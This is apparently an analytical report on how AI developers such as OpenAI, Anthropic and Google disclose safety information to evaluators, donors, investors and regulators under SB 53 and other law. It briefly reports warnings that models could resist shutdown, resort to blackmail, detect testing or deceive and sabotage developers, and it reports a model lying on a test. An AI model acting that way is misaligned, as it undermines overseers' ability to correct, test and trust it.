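A company has decent reasons not to publish details about people it has dismissed, but they don't explain why it would keep those details from the people themselves. The three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled, and Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to send them one.

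OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in an earlier case and probably regretted it. In April 2024 it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, notes that Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly what he had done wrong, which made OpenAI look worse. A company's lawyers may prefer a vague accusation, even when the evidence is good, because it is harder to rebut.

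Both sides agree that some of the three used an app that OpenAI hadn't approved to discuss work with Greenblatt. Neither side has shown publicly whether any secret reached him, and neither can use the deleted messages to prove its case. Disappearing messages are a poor choice for someone whose job is to handle evidence in an inquiry into his own employer, though Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley and many people there do use them.

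The dismissals could also be a mistake made under pressure. Balesni said that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. OpenAI's answers would do more to settle the matter than further statements about trust.

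### What staff may tell an outside evaluator

In September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in bringing in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to drop this commitment. In a letter published on 8 October, they urged OpenAI to keep the commitment, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and protect open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on how staff could work with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

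OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with the recommendations and was finalising contracts with assessors. Mowshowitz observed that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The researchers' worst fear, that OpenAI would cut METR off, had therefore not come true.

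The agreements are more restrictive about conversations with staff. Under the agreement with Apollo Research, another of the four organisations, OpenAI selects the employees whom the assessors may speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A worried employee who isn't on the list therefore can't speak to Apollo in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

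Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the findings. If a tester at Larkfield told similar assessors that a time limit had cut off 20 of the hacking attempts, they could confirm this from the logs. But if she told them that a manager had ordered her not to rerun the test, there might be no record of the order, and they would then need Larkfield to confirm its own misconduct.

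The rule reasonably protects a company from rumours, but it also makes evidence of who knew what, and when, the hardest kind to publish.

OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. Its employees need to be on the list to speak to assessors, but assessors can ask to speak to others. They can also ask for a formal statement about things they learn informally. Anthropic chose a different default in its October agreement with METR, telling employees that they should share information except in certain categories, such as the design of its models.

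### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains the main US whistleblower protection written for staff at AI developers. It bars a frontier developer from punishing a covered employee for certain reports, and from using a contract or policy to prevent them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53 itself, for instance by making a materially misleading statement about such a risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

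If Larkfield's tester reasonably believes that the company broke SB 53 by leaving the time limit out of its system card, her protection under that law depends on whom she tells.

| Whom she tells | Does SB 53 protect her? |
|---|---|
| Her manager, or a safety colleague with authority to investigate | Yes |
| The California Attorney General | Yes |
| A federal authority | Yes |
| An outside evaluator who works in Larkfield's office | No |
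| A journalist or a donor | No |

If Larkfield dismisses her after a protected report, she has to show that the report probably contributed to the decision. Larkfield must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with their directors every quarter. This could help with the problem described earlier, in which warnings never reach the board.

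The definition of a covered employee includes only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. It excludes contractors, although outside firms build some of the tests. It also excludes an accountant who notices that the company's figure for safety compute includes idle chips. Another California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government or to a superior. That law would help the accountant if the false figure broke a law, for example by deceiving donors, but not if the company had only broken a voluntary promise.

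SB 53 would probably not have covered what Korbak and Balesni told Greenblatt or METR, because Greenblatt and METR are neither public authorities nor part of OpenAI. It is less clear whether the law would have covered the concerns they raised inside the company. Balesni discussed his proposal on readable reasoning with a senior executive and a board member, which is the kind of channel the law is meant to cover. But a court would still have to decide whether a warning about the future design of models describes a "specific" danger.

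European law goes further in some respects. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also protects contractors and former staff. It can protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. In the United States, Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect AI workers who report serious safety risks to federal authorities, even when no law has been broken. Neither the directive nor the bill would clearly protect an employee who tells a newspaper that a company has fallen behind on a voluntary safety pledge without saying so.

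## What donors, charity regulators and investors are told

The people who fund an AI developer rarely see the test logs and budgets that its staff see. Donors read grant reports, charity regulators read tax filings, and investors read a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. All of these documents can be accurate about the money and still mislead readers about how much safety work it paid for.

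### Restricted gifts and displacement

A recipient can spend an unrestricted gift on anything within its mission, from chips to rent. US accounting rules require nonprofits to report donor-restricted money separately, and donors of restricted gifts usually ask for a report on how the recipient spent the money. Tax law requires a private foundation that gives to a for-profit company to obtain such reports. The recipient of an unrestricted gift owes little more than its general accounts unless the grant agreement requires more.

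A complete and truthful report on a restricted gift can still mislead the donor. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier, plans to spend $30 million of its own money on safety research next year. A foundation then gives it $10 million restricted to safety research, and Larkfield cuts its own share to $22 million. Larkfield can truthfully report that it spent the whole gift on safety research, even though its total safety spending is only $2 million more than it had planned without the gift.

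| Source of safety spending | Plan before the gift | After the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's own money | $30 million | $22 million |
| Restricted gift | None | $10 million |
| Total | $30 million | $32 million |

Larkfield can produce receipts for the whole $10 million, and an auditor would confirm that every dollar paid for safety research. But safety spending has risen by only $2 million. The other $8 million replaced Larkfield's own money, which the company could then spend on anything, including more powerful models. Economists call this displacement, or crowding out.

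A donation for safety work can replace money the developer would otherwise have spent on it, even if nobody plans this. A finance director with a fixed budget might see that the safety team has outside funding and give the next $8 million to a team that doesn't. The researchers who write the donor's report may never learn what their budget would have been without the gift.

Displacement is hard to prove because it depends on what Larkfield would otherwise have done. If poor sales would have forced it to cut safety research to $22 million anyway, the gift added its full $10 million. The best evidence is a budget that Larkfield approved before it knew about the gift, since a company that expects a donation can easily write down a more generous plan.

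A donor can guard against displacement by making the company promise to keep its own spending above a stated level. US law has similarly long required federal education grants to schools in poor areas to add to state and local money rather than replace it. Without such a clause, the loss is sometimes smaller than Larkfield's. Economists who study grants to local governments have often found that more of the money stays where the donor put it than theory predicts.

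### What OpenAI told its early supporters

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In its launch announcement, it wrote that it wanted to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make a financial return. It also wrote that its funders had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction over the next few years.

OpenAI's nonprofit never received most of the $1 billion in funding it had announced. In March 2024 OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Emails it published at the same time show that Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk urged them to announce $1 billion instead, arguing that the smaller sum would look hopeless next to what Google was spending, and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide.

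The announcement was accurate if Musk meant his offer, but it relied heavily on his private assurance. Anyone who expected the lab to receive $1 billion overestimated its funding by a factor of about seven.

Some of OpenAI's early donations came without restrictions. In 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years for general support, and one of its leaders joined OpenAI's board. A board seat gives a donor information and a vote, but no legal right to insist that the money go to safety.

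### OpenAI's tax filings

Most US charities must file a public Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service every year, covering their mission, activities and finances. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), OpenAI's nonprofit listed $51 million in expenses for 2018 but only $3.3 million for 2019, the year in which OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary. In 2024 the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions and gave $7.6 million in grants.

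OpenAI's research had moved into its for-profit business, so anyone who used the Form 990 to follow its safety work would have lost sight of most of it in 2019. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who specialises in nonprofits, told WTOP News that the forms were not well suited to showing how far OpenAI's activities served its charitable mission.

The 2024 filing includes some safety grants. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley for superalignment research. Together these made up about a quarter of the year's grants. Readers could not have learned from the filing alone that OpenAI disbanded its own Superalignment team that same year.

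The mission statement in OpenAI's 2024 filing has attracted more attention than the grants. In an article for The Conversation, a scholar of nonprofit accountability compared it with earlier forms. For 2022 and 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". For 2024, it dropped "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and wrote "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The scholar takes this as an explicit signal that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety.

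The new wording on the 2024 tax form is weak evidence that OpenAI's purpose changed that year, though it is good evidence of how OpenAI chose to describe itself. OpenAI's Charter, which sets out the principles behind its work, had described the mission in almost exactly the same words since 2018, and has a separate section on safety. Whoever prepared the form may simply have copied the official wording. But OpenAI filed the form in late 2025, when it was completing a restructuring that made it easier for investors to profit, and dropping both phrases then without an explanation was bound to look deliberate.

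### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He claimed that they had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning the charity into a business. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted more than $130 billion returned to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the restructuring undone.

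OpenAI replied that Musk's donations had not come with a commitment to remain a nonprofit, and that he himself had pushed for a for-profit arm and left when he couldn't control it. The parties therefore disagreed about whether the gifts were restricted. A signed agreement stating the restriction would have made that question much easier to answer.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury of nine unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, California law allows three years for a charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, and the jury never decided whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to the original mission.

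The jury found only that Musk knew, or should have known, enough to sue earlier. It did not decide whether OpenAI kept its promises to its donors. Donors' cases can also fail because the donor lacks standing, the legal right to sue, since US law leaves most enforcement of charitable duties to state attorneys general. Musk's case reached a jury, so it did not fail on standing.

Both sides made claims that the verdict didn't support. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said it confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury made no finding about Musk's motives. Musk correctly wrote that the court hadn't ruled on the merits, but according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, he added that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity". He said he would appeal.

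Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyer that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. That remark also concerned timing. The public has testimony on the merits but no ruling. For example, two law professors told the jury that they saw no problem with the for-profit entity.

Musk testified that he had waited to sue because he believed Altman's reassurances. The jury didn't accept this as a reason for suing late, but the problem is real for donors. A reassuring report makes a donor less likely to investigate, and the time limit may keep running if the donor already has enough information to be suspicious. Donors who receive overly optimistic reports every year could therefore lose their right to sue, even if the recipient sincerely believes what it reports.

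### The California memorandum

Attorneys general face fewer of these obstacles. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states, and both reviewed OpenAI's restructuring. According to the Delaware Department of Justice (2025), OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, then changed the plan after the two offices intervened. OpenAI (2025) had written to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejecting a petition against its plans and stating that it was "fully compliant with its legal obligations".

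In the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must take its stated public purpose into account. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and a stake of about 26%.

Bonta agreed not to object, on terms set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve on the nonprofit's board but not the company's.

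The memorandum also creates several duties to report.

| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A report demonstrating the company's progress toward its mission | The public | At least yearly |
| Meetings with senior company staff | The attorney general's office | Quarterly, or more often if needed |
| Meetings with members of a nonprofit board committee | The attorney general's office | Twice a year |
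| The contract giving the safety committee its approval right | The attorney general | Promptly, with any major amendments |
| Major changes to the safety committee's authority | The attorney general | In advance |
| Plans to change the company's control, mission or key share rights, or to move either headquarters out of California | The attorney general | At least 21 days before the nonprofit consents |

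Only the yearly report has to be public. The memorandum doesn't require it to include safety spending, compute, incidents or test results. The report is also meant to "demonstrate" progress, which encourages OpenAI to select its successes. Such a report could be entirely true and still leave readers with little idea of how safe OpenAI's models are.

The attorney general should learn more from the meetings, since OpenAI has to provide timely information about its operations beforehand. But under the memorandum, he is relying "expressly and solely" on the company's information and representations, which OpenAI has asserted are accurate in all material respects. His agreement not to object is conditional on OpenAI having omitted no material facts.

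That condition gives OpenAI a strong reason to disclose fully, and it applies to honest omissions as well as deliberate ones. However, it doesn't help the state find omissions. The memorandum lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the major changes listed in the last row of the table. It doesn't provide for routine audits of what OpenAI says about safety.

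None of these duties applied to the new mission wording in the tax filing. The notice requirement covers changes to the mission in the company's charter, and a Form 990 isn't part of the charter. The form became public in November 2025, a month after Bonta's office signed the memorandum. The scholar in The Conversation notes that the memorandum doesn't show whether Bonta knew about the change.

### Two assessments by critics

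Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, reviewed the agreements point by point in September 2026. Of the 20 commitments it assessed, it rated five as met and eight as "presumed" met, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. It rated three as potentially breached, one as partly met, and three as uncertain or not yet due. The large number of presumptions shows how little outsiders can verify a year into agreements meant to protect the public.

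One possible breach concerns the rule that directors consider only the mission when they make safety decisions. The coalition argues that the Hugging Face attack casts doubt on OpenAI's compliance. The attack is good evidence that OpenAI's safeguards failed, but the rule is about directors' reasons, and directors who cared only about the mission could still have overlooked a weak test environment. Minutes of the relevant meetings would be far better evidence of their reasons.

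The coalition's strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour came from Musk's trial. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that it had formally requested delays to two models and had caused other delays by asking for more data. The memorandum did not oblige OpenAI to tell the public this. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". His description of the nonprofit is odd because its safety committee can halt a release.

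In October, a year after the deal, critics published an *OpenAI Report Card*, which concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The coalition had complained that the nonprofit lacked the required second separate director. OpenAI then met that requirement on 9 September by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards. The card also lists contracts and negotiations between OpenAI and companies in which Altman or other directors hold personal stakes.

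The card is less reliable on safety. Its summary says that OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring and has "since then" dissolved four safety groups. But the card's longer version gives the period as roughly two years and starts with Superalignment, which OpenAI disbanded in May 2024, well over a year before the restructuring. The card also says the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource its safety committee properly. The clause actually requires the company to provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably requests, so the Foundation wouldn't break it by asking for too little.

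Both mistakes happened to strengthen the critics' case, but they don't affect the card's point about the boards, which OpenAI's own announcements confirm.

### Grants pledged and grants paid

The OpenAI Foundation's reports about itself mostly cover its grants. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience" without saying when it would spend the money. In March 2026 it wrote that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. That figure includes early investments toward the $25 billion, so adding the two sums would count some of the money twice.

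| Stage | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged, with no deadline | $25 billion | October 2025 |
| Awarded in grants | About $41 million | During 2025 |
| Expected over the following year | At least $1 billion | March 2026 |
| Approved as grant commitments | $1 billion | By early December 2026 |
| Paid out of those commitments | Several hundred million dollars | By early December 2026 |

The figure for 2025 comes from the Foundation's latest tax filing, which the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes. The last two figures come from TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news item that attributes them to the same filing. The filing covers only 2025, so the two figures more likely came from the Foundation itself. If they are right, the Foundation has approved the first billion ahead of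 schedule but has not yet paid much of it. Whether it has already met its commitment depends on whether "invest" means approving a grant or paying it.

Almost none of the OpenAI Foundation's 2025 grant money went to safety research. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that the Foundation awarded $40.5 million that December to 208 community organisations, which leaves less than about $1 million of the year's grants for everything else. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) covers a second round of $50 million for 163 nonprofits working on things like housing advice, the arts and local news. The Foundation describes these grants accurately, and they may well do good, but they aren't evidence of spending on AI safety.

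The $25 billion is harder to assess because the Foundation hasn't said how it will divide the money between health and AI resilience. Resilience is also a broad term. Observer reports that it includes model safety, protections for young users, and preparation for biological threats, whether natural or caused by AI. A single total for resilience wouldn't show how much went to each.

Critics also say the Foundation is spending too slowly. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and $1 billion is about 0.6% of that. Not For Private Gain contrasts the Foundation's planned spending with the 5% a year that private foundations must pay out, which would be over $8 billion. A slow start is understandable, because the Foundation isn't a private foundation and nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI shares, which it can't easily sell, but it is harder to reconcile with Altman's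 expectation that OpenAI would have artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026.

RAISE US, a nonprofit coalition that helps American workers adapt to AI, also raises a version of the displacement problem. The Foundation became a founding partner in June 2026. Several other partners, including Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft, appeared to contribute from their for-profit businesses. If OpenAI's for-profit company would otherwise have paid a share, the Foundation's grant saved it that expense. The Foundation could report the grant accurately and readers would still not know whether this had happened.

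### How a prospectus changes the liability

An investor who relies on a false safety statement has better legal protection if the statement is in a prospectus. The prospectus is the main part of the registration statement, usually a Form S-1, that a US company files with the SEC when it wants to sell shares to the public.

| Law | Who can sue | What it covers | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|---|
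| Rule 10b-5 | Investors and the SEC | False or misleading statements connected with buying or selling securities | Scienter |
| Section 11 of the Securities Act | Investors who bought the registered shares | The registration statement, once it takes effect | None for the company |
| Section 17(a)(2) of the same Act | The SEC | Getting money through false or misleading statements when selling securities | Negligence |

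The difference between the first two rows comes partly from the wording of the laws. Rule 10b-5 rests on a statute aimed at "manipulative or deceptive" conduct, and the Supreme Court decided in 1976 that this requires more than carelessness. The rule also covers many kinds of statements, including interviews and social media posts, so without a scienter requirement companies could be sued over any mistake. Section 11 covers only one document, which the company prepares when it is asking investors for money and knows far more than they do. Congress therefore made the company liable for even honest errors in it.

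Suppose Larkfield writes in its prospectus that control research gets 10% of its compute, when the true figure is 6% and a software fault misled everyone. A claim under Rule 10b-5 would fail because nobody knew or recklessly ignored the truth. Under Section 11, investors could recover their losses if the error was material, meaning a reasonable investor would have considered it important. Larkfield could reduce the damages by proving that the shares fell for some other reason. Its directors and the banks selling the shares could escape liability by showing they had investigated reasonably, which gives them a strong motive to ask where the 10% came from.

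Statements of opinion get more protection than statements of fact. Under a 2015 Supreme Court decision, a company that writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" hasn't made a false statement merely because the safeguards fail, provided it believed what it wrote. It may still have misled investors if it left out facts that undercut the opinion, such as a warning from its own testers.

These rules encourage companies to list every risk they can identify and to promise very little. Few investors sue because a prospectus overstated the risks, but any precise commitment could turn out to be wrong. A prospectus is therefore likely to be the most carefully checked account of a developer's safety work, but one of the least specific.

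### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1 in June 2026 and filed publicly on 26 October. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models could resist shutdown or resort to blackmail to stay in operation. It also acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

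Some of the warnings limit what readers should conclude from Anthropic's other safety reports. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company as writing that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". The September draft went further, describing models' possible awareness of being tested as "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (quoted in Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). An investor who read only a system card with good results might easily miss how uncertain those results were.

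Anthropic's IPO filing makes limited safety commitments compared with its warnings about AI risk. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic says it uses strict guardrails and special access for trusted users to prevent misuse. The article also mentions a $200 million commitment to work with governments on the economic effects of AI, but this money is not for technical safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the filing, concludes that Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

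The draft gave no figure for safety spending. Anthropic described safety work as "resource-intensive" and said that its returns were unclear and that it competed with computing power and staff for limited funds. It may have left out its recent 6% estimate for research compute because it wasn't confident enough in the method to accept liability for it, or because one week in July is a poor guide to a business. Either would be a sensible reason, but investors still have no audited figure for something that Anthropic presents as central to its identity.

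Readers disagree about whether the filing is candid. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. thezvi thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The length of the risk section doesn't settle this, since lawyers write such sections mainly to protect the company.

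A better test is whether the filing describes something that has already happened as something that might happen. US courts have allowed investors to sue other companies over such risk factors. Anthropic did fairly well on this test because it cited its recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous models can do.

Investors can also be misled about safety in the opposite direction. In the draft, Anthropic said that staying at the frontier inherently involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models. Its later decision to delay the next model may please people worried about AI risk, but someone who bought shares expecting uninterrupted releases could object.

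Shareholders who want Anthropic to keep its safety commitments will have little power to make it do so, though they can sue over what the prospectus said about those commitments. thezvi explains that a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, while a separate trust elects most of the board.

### An SEC case about overstated AI

The SEC has acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In January 2025 it settled a case against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold restaurants an AI system for taking drive-through orders. The SEC found that the company had not disclosed that another firm owned and operated the speech technology in Presto's early systems. Presto later claimed that its own version eliminated the need for human order-taking, but people still had to help with most orders.

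The SEC relied on Section 17(a)(2), so it didn't need to show that anyone at Presto had lied. It also found that Presto lacked proper disclosure controls. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid no fine, partly because of its poor finances and its cooperation.

A developer that told investors "our staff review every high-risk test" could face a similar case if automated systems did most of the reviewing. The SEC would have to show that the claim was material, which is harder for a safety procedure than for a product's main selling point. Anthropic may have made materiality easier to show by writing in its own draft that "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. A company that tells investors safety will help it make money can't easily claim later that investors had no reason to care whether its safety statements were true.

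## What governments are told

Until 2026, most of what developers told governments about safety rested on voluntary pledges. It therefore carried much less legal risk than statements in a prospectus, which can cost a developer money in court if they are false.

### Pledges in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House, among other things, that they would publish a report on each significant new model they released to the public, covering its safety tests and limitations. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to be open about how they followed them. They could withhold details that would increase risk or expose sensitive commercial information.

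Neither text set a deadline for the report on a particular model. Outside researchers have since scored companies on the White House pledges, but a poor score carries no penalty.

A company could also meet a deadline by publishing very little. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in February 2025. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the draft as mostly placeholders and says a fuller version came in August, six months late. That version barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

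### When Google considered a model released

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to subscribers on 25 March 2025 and to free users a few days later. It didn't publish a model card, its name for a system card, with the release. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch in early April that the company considered the release "experimental". She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when it made the model generally available.

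The first card appeared on 16 April and was only six pages long. Google published more detail on its safety tests at the end of the month and made the model generally available on 17 June.

In an open letter released by the campaign group PauseAI in August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google told Time that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute had checked its models.

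The first card was 22 days late by the parliamentarians' definition and almost nine weeks early by Google's. Calling the model experimental is a poor excuse, even though software companies commonly use that label for unfinished products. The White House pledge covered public releases, and anyone who could misuse the finished model could already misuse the experimental one. The report was late rather than false, because Google didn't claim to have published a card when it hadn't. Google's later assurance that it was fulfilling its commitments is more questionable, because an official who read it could easily assume that the safety report had come out with the model.

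A similar argument arose in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google had promised new risk tests after "a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing tests applied. Google later said that it had run more tests and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, Google's first answer was wrong, though the spokesperson could have given it in good faith from an outdated briefing.

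### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

California's SB 53 turned promises of this kind into legal duties in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies meet that description.

These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. By the day they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

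These rules would have settled most of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google would have had trouble convincing a court that free users of a chat app were mainly there to evaluate the model, even if it said the experimental release was a way to gather feedback.

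California's SB 53 lists ten topics that a company's framework must cover but lets the company decide what to promise on each. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, as saying that the law requires a company to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

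Because a precise promise can now lead to a penalty, companies have a reason to keep their detailed promises out of the legally binding document. Gallagher argues that Anthropic did this shortly before the law took effect, by publishing a much thinner framework for legal compliance alongside its voluntary policy. OpenAI also has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is its official framework under SB 53. Its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers much of the same ground and can go beyond what the law requires. A regulator who checks only the binding document may miss a broken promise in the other one.

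### What the good-faith exception forgives

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that is both reasonable and made in good faith.

The exception covers only statements. A developer that fails to follow its framework has no equivalent defence in the act, however sincere it was.

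Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier, promises in its framework to test the final version of every model. Its staff test a version three weeks older than the one it releases, but Larkfield states in the system card that it tested the model as its framework requires.

| What the writer of the card knew | Good faith? | Reasonable? | Liable for the statement? | Liable for the missing test? |
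|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knew the final version was untested | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A tester had warned her, and she didn't ask further | Doubtful | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody had warned her, and she didn't check | Yes | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| She checked the test log, but a software fault had mislabelled the version | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

An honest error therefore excuses a company for the incorrect statement in its system card, but not for failing to run the test. This seems sensible. If every honest mistake in a system card led to a penalty, companies would write less in their cards. But a promise to run a test is worth little if a company can skip the test by accident without consequences.

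The exception also gives companies a reason to check their facts, since a record of who checked a claim is the best evidence that it was reasonable. But the law doesn't specify whose good faith counts. If Larkfield's testers know that the final version is untested but the writer doesn't, a court would have to decide whether the company can rely on the writer's honest belief despite what the testers knew.

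The law's effect on what companies say is disputed. In a LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, one participant argued that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The exception weakens that reason for a company that has checked its claims carefully, and companies can't stay silent in the reports that SB 53 requires. The worry is more plausible for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary.

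The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. An earlier version of the bill set the cap at $10 million, according to the California Assembly analysis.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" rule

The first public dispute over SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating. The Midas Project said that under the Preparedness Framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging its work, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

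OpenAI answered in a note near the end of its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous and could give the impression that a High cyber rating always required these safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when the rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence the model had this ability.

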